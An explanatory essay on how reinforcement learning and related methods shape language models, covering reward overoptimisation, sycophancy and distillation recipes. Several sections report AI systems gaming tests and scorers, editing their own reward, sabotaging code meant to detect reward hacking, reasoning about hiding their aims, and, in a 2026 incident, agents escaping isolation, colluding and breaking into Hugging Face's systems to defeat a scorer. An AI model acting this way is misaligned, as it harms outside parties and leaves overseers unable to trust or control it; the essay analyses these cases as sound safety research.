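They support this account with a theorem about a simplified transformer. It implies that SFT fails on methods that are rare in its training data, while RL learns every correct method equally well. But the simplified network starts with all its trainable weights at zero, so it initially favours no method. A pretrained model is more like the three-answer example, in which the policy gradient favours the good answer that the model already gives more often.

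The scores for general reasoning also call for caution. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the RL model scored 45.7%, the untrained model 9.2%, and a model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem 1.1%. Random guessing would normally score higher than 1%, so the SFT model probably failed to give its answers in a form the grading program could read. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the RL and SFT models' averages over twelve tests. Following a requested format is a useful ability, but losing it does not mean the model is unable to reason outside mathematics.

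Hou and colleagues compared sources of SFT data on a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, using the same total number of answers as in RL. The table gives average scores for general reasoning.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL | 42.5 |
| SFT, all answers from the RL-trained model | 42.1 |
| SFT, half from the RL-trained model and half from Qwen3-14B | 42.6 |
| SFT, all answers from Qwen3-14B | 39.7 |

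SFT thus matched RL when at least half of its data came from a model trained with RL. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best mixture took 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model. As in the toy task with digits, a supervised loss did as well as a policy gradient once it had suitable answers, but producing those answers required RL. With the same number of answers from the larger model alone, SFT finished 2.8 points behind.

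## Whether reward gives a language model goals

Nobody concludes from a falling cross-entropy loss that a model wants a low loss. Reinforcement learning invites that kind of conclusion, because its textbooks describe an agent that maximises reward. From there it is a short step to a model that wants reward and will deceive people or tamper with its scores to get it. That step combines three claims:

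- Selection: training makes behaviour that scored well more common.
- Representation: the trained model contains information about what earns a score, and uses it.
- Pursuit: the model aims at the score as an end in itself.

Suppose RL trains a model to write programs that pass tests, and the model starts copying the expected outputs into its programs instead of computing them. Selection alone could explain this, since such programs passed. If the model works out which outputs the tests check, it also represents what earns the score. To pursue the score, it would have to prefer a passing score to a working program when it could have only one.

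The policy gradient supports only the selection claim. In R(y) × ∇ ln π(y | x), the reward scales the update made after the answer is complete. It is not an input to the network, and in single-answer RLHF the model never receives its score.

### Turner's argument against reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what RL-trained systems optimise for. He was writing about policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. By a reward optimiser he means a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. One of his examples is an AI that puts rubbish in a bin while a trainer presses a button to reward it. The argument has five steps:

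1. A reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action.
2. When the AI puts rubbish away, those computations are mostly about rubbish, bins and movement.
3. Early in training, the network has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. It is no more likely to act for the sake of reward than for the sake of seeing a blue wall.
4. By the time the AI understands the button, it already has aims that concern rubbish. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin, so those aims count against pressing it.
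5. RL will therefore not usually produce a reward optimiser.

Turner also answers two objections. The first is that some theorems guarantee that RL converges to the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume the learner tries every action, and a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects for high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks reward and one that seeks red things get the same reward, so training favors neither. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not make that their overriding aim.

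The third step is the weakest when applied to language models. A pretrained model's training text includes discussions of RL, reward hacking and fictional machines that will do anything for a reward. Reasoning about reward can therefore appear in its first RL samples, and training can then strengthen it. Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that standard RL will not produce them spontaneously. The fourth step assumes that the system has stable aims and plans to protect them. Turner's reply about selection shows that reward need not become the goal, but for the same reason it cannot rule out that outcome.

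### The case for reward-seeking

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) reaches a more worrying conclusion about a powerful network that developers train with human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks. Such a model would learn a great deal about the world, including how people train and score it. Raters would make systematic mistakes, such as approving a report that looks sound but hides a failure. On those tasks, a model that does what it predicts raters will approve would score higher than an honest one. Cotra calls this pursuit of high scores "playing the training game". The model might do it because it values reward, or because high scores protect some other goal from further training.

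The pressure towards score-seeking depends on how often the scoring is wrong. Suppose the scoring is right on 98% of tasks, and an honest policy and a score-seeking one both earn 1 on all of them. On the other 2%, the score-seeking policy earns 1 and the honest policy earns 0. The score-seeking policy's average reward is then 1.00, and the honest policy's is 0.98. This difference comes entirely from the wrongly scored tasks, so better scoring reduces the pressure towards score-seeking.

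Training on varied tasks could make a model more likely to learn to work out what the scorer will reward, because that helps with every task, whereas a trick for passing coding tests helps only with coding. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses toy models to formalise the idea that RL in diverse environments favours such general patterns, if what the model learns in one environment transfers to others. But following the instructions is just as general, and is rewarded equally wherever the scoring is correct.

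More recent work compares motives by how well they would survive training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a reward-seeker, a model with an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and a model driven by a patchwork of habits can all behave in ways that RL rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads directly to rewarded behaviour, but argues that the same reasons make several similar motives plausible, such as a desire to be the kind of model that developers deploy. Which motive a model has matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, models that behave identically in training can behave very differently in deployment. That post also notes that the approach leaves out how a model's motives might change when it reflects on them.

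Even a model that faithfully pursued its reward function might not pursue what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, raters may reward citations because cited answers are usually accurate. A model that pursued citations as an end would have no reason to make sure the sources existed.

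### What changes when RL reweights a predictor

Another approach, proposed in 2022 by a writer known as Janus, is to view the pretrained model as a simulator. When someone speaks in the text, the model has to predict what that person would say. On this view, the goals belong to the characters. A model that continues a detective story can write the murderer's plan in one paragraph and the detective's in the next without having either character's goal.

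This description fits pretraining because the next token always comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted. A model therefore gains nothing by steering towards passages that are easier to predict. In RL, however, an early token becomes more likely if what came after it scored well. When a model works with tools over many steps, RL can reinforce an early action because of its later effects. The resulting behaviour is goal-directed in at least a weak sense, although the goal may be, for example, to fix a program rather than to get a high score.

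With a strong KL penalty, RL mostly reweights what the reference model could already produce. If some of its answers are typical of a frank expert and others of a flatterer, a reward that slightly favours flattery makes the flattering answers more common. The training text also includes stories about machines that scheme for reward, and a model could come to imitate such a character after RL. Turner gives this as one of his reasons for taking reward-seeking more seriously.

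The simulator view becomes less informative with more RL. A model trained for a long time with little or no KL penalty need not resemble any author in its pretraining data. For example, the "dhdhdhdh" solutions that got full marks from Karpathy's judge did not imitate anybody.

### True quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of optimising heavily for an imperfect score. Because human labels are expensive, they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised for a proxy's score and recorded the gold model's score.

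They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of KL(π‖π_init), the divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
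- RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2 and is back to its starting score by d = 4. The peak is at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or choosing from about 150 answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, RL peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting score at d = 7.4.

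Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their scores held up better as optimization increased. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score that RL reached at a given divergence. It acted like stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

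Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on short answers may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the true score keeps rising with the proxy, by half as much on average.

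This is strong evidence for selection but not for pursuit. Best-of-n never changes the language model's parameters, so it cannot give the model a new goal, yet it produces the same rise and fall. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula fits DPO-family methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

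Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%, and only if K grows to match. The paper's theory describes optimisation as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many random draws, which again needs no agent with a goal.

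### Sycophancy before and after preference training

A slight bias among raters would be enough to produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though it looks like a model seeking approval. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that disagrees. The Bradley–Terry scores then differ by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so a model that agreed 10% of the time would now agree 45% of the time.

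The measurements only partly fit this account. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked a 52-billion-parameter assistant during RL against a preference model. The assistant's feedback on users' work and its answers to factual questions became more sycophantic, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise summarises earlier work as showing that some types of sycophancy can grow stronger after RLHF. However, in 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

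Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think these studies disagree partly because they count changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on both how strongly a suggestion influences the model and how sure the model was beforehand. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so the log of their ratio is ln 8, or about 2.1. A user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.4. The log ratio has fallen by about 1.9, but the model's answer is the same. The same fall would have made a model that started at 0.6 and 0.3 switch to the wrong answer.

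Tests on 13 versions of five open model families, using four sets of multiple-choice questions, showed two behaviours with different origins. When the question came with a claim about the answer, every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. This kind of deference therefore comes from pretraining, where human-written text presumably shows the same pattern. When the user objected after the model had answered ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model, including versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning after pretraining.

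Models already give in to objections after SFT, so giving in does not require a reward. Reward may still have contributed indirectly, because SFT datasets often contain answers from chatbots trained with RLHF. When the objection named an alternative, most post-trained models also abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones, which Yao and colleagues interpret as compliance with the user, not a response to evidence. These results support the selection claim for some kinds of sycophancy, but they do not show that a model represents the user's approval as a quantity to increase.

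### From reward hacking to sabotage

Reward hacking usually means getting a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. Turner distinguishes this from acting to raise the reward signal for its own sake, and argues that nearly all known cases are of the first kind. Anthropic's 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* tested for the second kind. After training on a series of increasingly serious exploits, a model edited its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials in which it could do so. That counts against a strong general drive to tamper with reward, but the cases that did occur show that training on milder exploits can occasionally generalise to tampering.

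In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during RL also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to coding scores. They had continued the model's pretraining on documents that described ways to cheat, such as ending a test program early with a signal that it had succeeded, and then ran RL in real coding environments that were open to these cheats. The worse behavior appeared at about the same point as the cheating. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses.

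The cheating supports the selection claim. It supports only a limited version of the representation claim, because the team had given the model knowledge of the cheats. The sabotage is harder to explain by reward, since no training environment had rewarded it.

In another condition of the experiment, the prompts during RL told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. Both conditions rewarded the same conduct, so the reward function alone cannot account for the difference. On the simulator view, training strengthens the character that best fits the rewarded conduct, and cheating is evidence of a dishonest character only when it goes against instructions. If this view is right, RL can produce goals that nobody rewarded and that have nothing to do with reward.

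### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Cotra was one of the three. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

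OpenAI had meant to run the agents in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the strings that served as proof of success. They did not simply submit them, because they had inferred from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Most of the group's later work went into defeating this check. The attack grew out of that effort, and its main purpose seems to have been learning how the scorer worked.

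OpenAI had never implemented the check. The agents were therefore acting on a false belief about the scorer rather than repeating what had earned reward in that environment. This supports the representation claim much more strongly than any of the earlier experiments do. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their own records, the reason was always to trick the automated scorer. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

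The incident comes closer than the earlier cases to supporting the pursuit claim, because the agents planned for days around a passing score and tried to interfere with the scoring. But their task was impossible, so they could not choose between completing it and getting the score, which is the choice that defines Turner's reward optimiser. An agent that cared about finishing its assignment might also treat a pass as the closest it could get to finishing.

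Some of the agents' behavior is also hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score. Agents ran experiments for the group even though this risked failing their own tasks. Recruiters told some of them that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but an agent that cared only about its score would still have had no reason to help. METR reports that one reason agents joined was a general inclination to help "peers".

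OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes persistence as valuable but capable of amplifying misalignment. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI says a key driver was that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. RL could select for such persistence without the model having any desire for reward, because an attempt that the model abandons usually earns nothing. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it is unknown whether RL had this effect here. The agents' written reasoning may also not fully show what caused their actions, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

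### Is imitation safer?

A developer concerned about these risks might train only on demonstrations, which gives the model no score to exploit. But the model still learns whatever the demonstrations contain. Human text includes people who lie, flatter and scheme, and a model that predicts a schemer's next move well enough will scheme competently when the context makes scheming the likely continuation.

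Fine-tuning can also cause misconduct of kinds that the training examples don't contain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should rule over people. The effect did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. This matches Anthropic's finding about permission to cheat, although this training used no reward.

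Training on demonstrations from an RL-trained model may also transfer its bad habits. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, SFT on such a model's answers almost exactly reproduced its scores on general reasoning, and there is no obvious reason why the same data would transfer only its skills. Filtering helps only with faults that the filter can detect. Suppose an RL-trained model solves 60% of coding tasks honestly, cheats its way past the tests on 5% and fails the rest. If the developer keeps every program that passes, cheating rises from 5% of the original samples to 7.7% of the training data.

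A model can pass some traits to another through training data that looks harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This happened when both models had started from the same base network, as is common when developers train a new version on an older one's output.

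One advantage of imitating human demonstrations is that it gives the model no incentive to search for exploits that no demonstrator used, whereas RL will reinforce any exploit the model happens to sample. A developer who trains a model to imitate an RL-trained one loses much of this protection, because the earlier model's outputs may already include exploits it found during RL.

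## How later alignment methods recombine the same parts

Most alignment methods since InstructGPT rearrange the parts of its pipeline. They differ in who writes the training text, where the judgement behind the feedback comes from, and whether the feedback is a target to reproduce, a comparison between answers, or a score. The last column of the table gives the main fault to expect from each combination.

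| Method | Who writes the text? | Form of feedback | Source of the judgement | Fault to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Target | Whoever wrote the answer | Errors in situations the demonstrations don't cover |
| RLHF | The current model | Score, from a model fitted to comparisons | People | Answers that exploit the reward model |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Other or earlier models | Comparison | People or a model | Little control over answers outside the dataset |
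| Constitutional AI | The model | Target, then score | A model applying written principles | The writer and the judge share blind spots |
| RL with verifiable rewards | The current model | Score for the whole answer | A check | Answers that pass the check without doing the task |
| Process supervision | The current or an earlier model | Score for each step | People, a model or a check | Steps written to score well |
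| On-policy distillation | The current model | Target for every token | Another model | Copies of the other model's faults |

Experiments have confirmed the first three predictions. Models trained to imitate a racing-game driver kept falling off the track, proxy reward scores kept rising after the gold score began to fall, and DPO on a fixed dataset did worse than DPO on fresh samples scored using the same comparisons.

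Developers can also change one part of a method and keep the others. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used the answers in SFT datasets to score the model's own answers. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each earned a higher reward the closer its embedding was to that of the dataset's answer. A wrong answer can still earn a high reward, because one with the wrong drug dose can have nearly the same embedding as one with the right dose. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after the new method on the same data, and 30.7% after SFT followed by the new method. With another dataset, the same model lost 5 points in mathematics after SFT and less than 1 after the new method, but SFT improved its programming more.

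### A model as the judge

Constitutional AI replaces many of the human comparisons in RLHF with a model's judgements. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for ways in which an answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The method has five steps:

1. A model that developers have already trained to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful responses.
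2. The model criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it. This step can repeat several times.
3. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model says which one fits a principle better.
5. Developers train a reward model on these judgements, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and run RL against it.

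The first three steps are supervised learning on model-written text, and the last two are RLHF with a different labeller. In step 4, the judge's probabilities are the labels. If the judge gives the first answer a probability of 0.8, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, so the team limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. With this limit, the reward model learns a difference of at most 0.41, compared with 4.6 for a probability of 0.99.

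As in RLHF, the policy can exploit the reward model. Bai and colleagues saw this in models trained for too long, which reacted harshly to harmful requests or added the same reassuring phrases to most answers. Harms that both the model writing the answers and the model judging them miss are harder to observe, because no person compares the answers for harm during training.

Some recent recipes reduce the separation between the model that writes answers and the model that judges them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes abandoning reward models that output a single number. For tasks that no simple program can check, the model being trained evaluates answers against written rubrics, and RL trains both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this produces robust scores with few human annotations. But a model with a false belief may state it in an answer and then approve that answer.

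*GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, compares three kinds of judge: rules, reward models that output a number, and language models that write evaluations. Rules are precise but cover only what a program can test. Reward models give steadier scores than language models but are easier for the policy to exploit. The developers combine all three. They also add answers by human experts, because training on model-written text alone tended to make the style verbose and formulaic.

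### A check as the judge

RLHF with PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. A verifiable reward makes the reward model unnecessary, and GRPO removes the value network by estimating the expected reward from other answers to the same prompt. According to the RLHF Book's *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, many developers of reasoning models also drop the KL penalty, because verifiable rewards are less prone to over-optimisation and removing the penalty lets the model explore further. The reference model is then unnecessary too, which leaves only the policy.

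Suppose the model writes four solutions to a maths problem and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- Right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

For agent tasks, GLM-5's developers don't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing gives relatively more weight to prompts on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail.

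A group in which all four answers get the same reward teaches the model nothing. This happens in 12.5% of groups when the model is right 50% of the time, and in 41% when it is right 20% of the time. Many developers therefore test the starting model on each problem first, for instance with 16 attempts, and keep only the problems it solves 20% to 80% of the time.

This filter removes the problems that the model cannot yet solve. Yu and colleagues describe methods that keep these problems, using SFT on demonstrations for prompts where every attempt failed and RL for prompts where some succeeded. The model therefore learns from text written by others on the first kind of prompt and from its own text on the second.

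A check can also reward the wrong behaviour, as it did when Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tests. A program that checks only the final number gives full marks to a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right answer.

### Scores for steps

Process supervision makes credit assignment easier by scoring each step of a solution. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4, step scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 let training reinforce the first three steps.

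In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected human labels for about 800,000 steps in model-written maths solutions and trained a reward model on them. When choosing among 1,860 solutions to each problem, this reward model picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. Step labels thus helped the reward model recognise good solutions, but the researchers did not train the policy against the step scores.

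When a process reward model scores each step of a solution, RL gives the policy a reason to exploit those scores. If the return is the sum of the step scores, ten trivial but correct steps earn more than a direct solution in four. Jie Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that summing step scores led to reward hacking, and that training was more stable when the return was the lowest score among the remaining steps. DeepSeek's R1 team had already listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because it is hard to define a step and to check automatically whether it is right.

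### A target for every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest form is SFT on the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) presents as learning from self-generated mistakes, the student writes the text:

1. The student samples an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the answer and outputs its own next-token probabilities at each position, without writing anything.
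3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.
4. The updated student samples new answers, and the process repeats.

This is close to DAgger with a language model as the expert, and it likewise combines RL's source of data with supervised feedback.

The usual loss is KL(student‖teacher), which developers can minimise with supervised learning or RL. Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, A, B and C, while the teacher assigns them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A supervised implementation computes the divergence from the two full distributions and differentiates it. An RL implementation samples one token and uses ln(teacher's probability / student's probability) as its advantage, which is −1.79 for A, +0.69 for B and +1.10 for C. The policy gradient for the logits, averaged over samples, is (−0.62, +0.44, +0.19).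 The supervised implementation updates the logits in the same direction, without the sampling noise.

*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes training with KL(teacher‖student) instead, still on text the student wrote. In the example, the update becomes the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2), as in SFT with the teacher's probabilities as labels. Developers can therefore choose the loss separately from who writes the text.

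On-policy distillation is also closely linked to RLHF. If the teacher were π*, the best policy under RLHF's objective, minimising KL(student‖teacher) over whole answers would have the same optimum as RL with the KL penalty.

Over whole answers, the return for an early token should include how well the student and teacher models agree on everything that follows. Most implementations simplify this by scoring each token on its own. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) treats the whole-answer version as an RL problem and calls the token-level version myopic, because it compares the models separately at each position. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so a token isn't penalized for leading the student into a passage that it handles badly.

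### Does the student's own text help?

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining several skills in one model. They used RL to train specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, all from one SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each subject on a scale where 0 is the checkpoint's performance and 1 is the specialist's.

| Method | Who writes the text? | Feedback | Average score |
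|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the specialists' weights | No further training | None | 0.33 |
| RL on one subject after another | The current model | Score | 0.78 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | The specialists | Target | 0.82 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | No further training | None | 0.86 |
| RL on all subjects together | The current model | Score | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Target | 0.94 |

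SFT and on-policy distillation used the same teachers, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether the teacher or the student should write the training text, although distillation also used more of the teachers' probabilities. In instruction following, both methods did about as well as the specialist. In software engineering, where a task takes many steps, SFT closed 65% of the gap and on-policy distillation closed 95%. One would expect this pattern if errors compound from step to step.

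The lead over joint RL is less certain. Most of it comes from a difference of 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, or 8 of its 500 problems. On-policy distillation also came close to its final level in software engineering after about 30,000 samples, whereas joint RL needed 150,000 or more per subject. However, distillation requires training the specialists first.

### When the teacher does not help

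The distillation loss doesn't measure whether an answer is right. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed the consequence in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved at mathematics and distilled it from its own checkpoint before RL, and it lost practically all its gains. They then tried a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, and the student fell to about the same level as in the first experiment. But teachers that had received further RL produced large gains in students that had not.

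The teacher's probabilities can also be poor targets when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. DAgger assumes an expert who knows what to do in any situation, but a teacher model that is given part of a student's faulty proof may predict more faulty steps. Li and colleagues found that the feedback became less reliable later in an answer, and that instability started there and spread to earlier tokens. Training worked better after a short stage of SFT on the teacher's answers. Ma and colleagues found that stable training depended on using teachers that had started from the student's own checkpoint.

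Limited exploration remains a problem, as in RL. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that KL(student‖teacher) puts little direct pressure on the student to adopt behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability but which the student never samples.

### The recipes of 2026

Lambert's *Training Overview* credits Xiaomi with the first report on combining specialists in this way. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages: general SFT, training of separate specialists mostly with RL, and on-policy distillation of those specialists into one student. During distillation, each prompt goes to the specialist teacher for its subject.

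The student matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests. Its gains over RL-trained teachers were at most 1.8 points, or about half a problem on a 30-problem contest. It fell furthest behind its best teacher in web search (6.3 points) and creative writing (3.9 points). In creative writing, that teacher was the student itself before distillation. By default, Xiaomi adds an advantage based on outcome rewards to the one from the teacher, so a student can in principle outperform its teachers.

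Other developers leave rewards out of this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the KL divergence as the entire objective for distilling from twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports turning off the checks while distilling from seven. DeepSeek replaced its final stage of mixed RL with distillation from more than ten teachers, each trained with SFT and GRPO. It computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because updates from sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable.

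GLM-5 goes through several rounds of RL with different aims, and each round can erode what the model learned in previous ones. Its developers repair this damage through distillation, using checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. This distillation needs only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO needs a group of answers to estimate the advantage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes merging just two specialists, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

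NVIDIA added distillation to the RL stages of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. NVIDIA also limited the negative feedback, because the logarithm of the ratio of teacher to student probability has no lower bound, so one very unlikely token could dominate an update. Replacing the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student keeps every advantage above ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

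Lambert notes that developers disagree widely about distillation. When they use only distillation in the last stage, no person or program judges the student's answers. People or programs judged the teachers' answers earlier, when the teachers were trained, so if a teacher learned to cheat on coding tests, its probabilities would push the student towards cheating too.

### Does RL create abilities or select them?

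All these recipes use RL to produce the specialists. Researchers disagree about whether RL with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 47.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 96%, while the RL model still solves only the easy one. The policy gradient could produce this result because it reinforces what the model already samples often.

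In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given few attempts, but that the base models overtook them when given many. The team concluded that the RL methods of the time mostly made models better at finding solutions that the base model could already produce. Distillation from a stronger model, in contrast, could extend the range of problems a model could solve.

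Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k also counts lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. When the researchers counted only attempts whose reasoning another model judged correct, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME for every number of attempts. The objection is weaker for programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

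Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier RL runs had been too short. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on varied tasks and found that it could now solve some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model may still have been able to solve them occasionally, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 97% chance of failing 256 times in a row. For a user, though, going from that rate to reliable success is hard to distinguish from gaining a new ability.

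*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separates some of these possibilities with a controlled experiment. The researchers wrote arithmetic problems with symbols in place of numbers, so that a pretrained model could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result, and others gave the result and asked for the starting value. The researchers used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, then ran GRPO on longer problems.

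Models that knew only the forwards method levelled off at about 60%, and those that knew only the backwards method at about 50%. The model that knew both reached at least 95%, because RL taught it which method suited which problem. The team saw no new method emerge. RL also made the existing methods more accurate, but only when the RL problems were harder than those in the SFT data. These were short runs on a small model with a KL penalty, so longer training might still produce new methods.

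Greater accuracy on steps the base model can already do can still have large effects. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.
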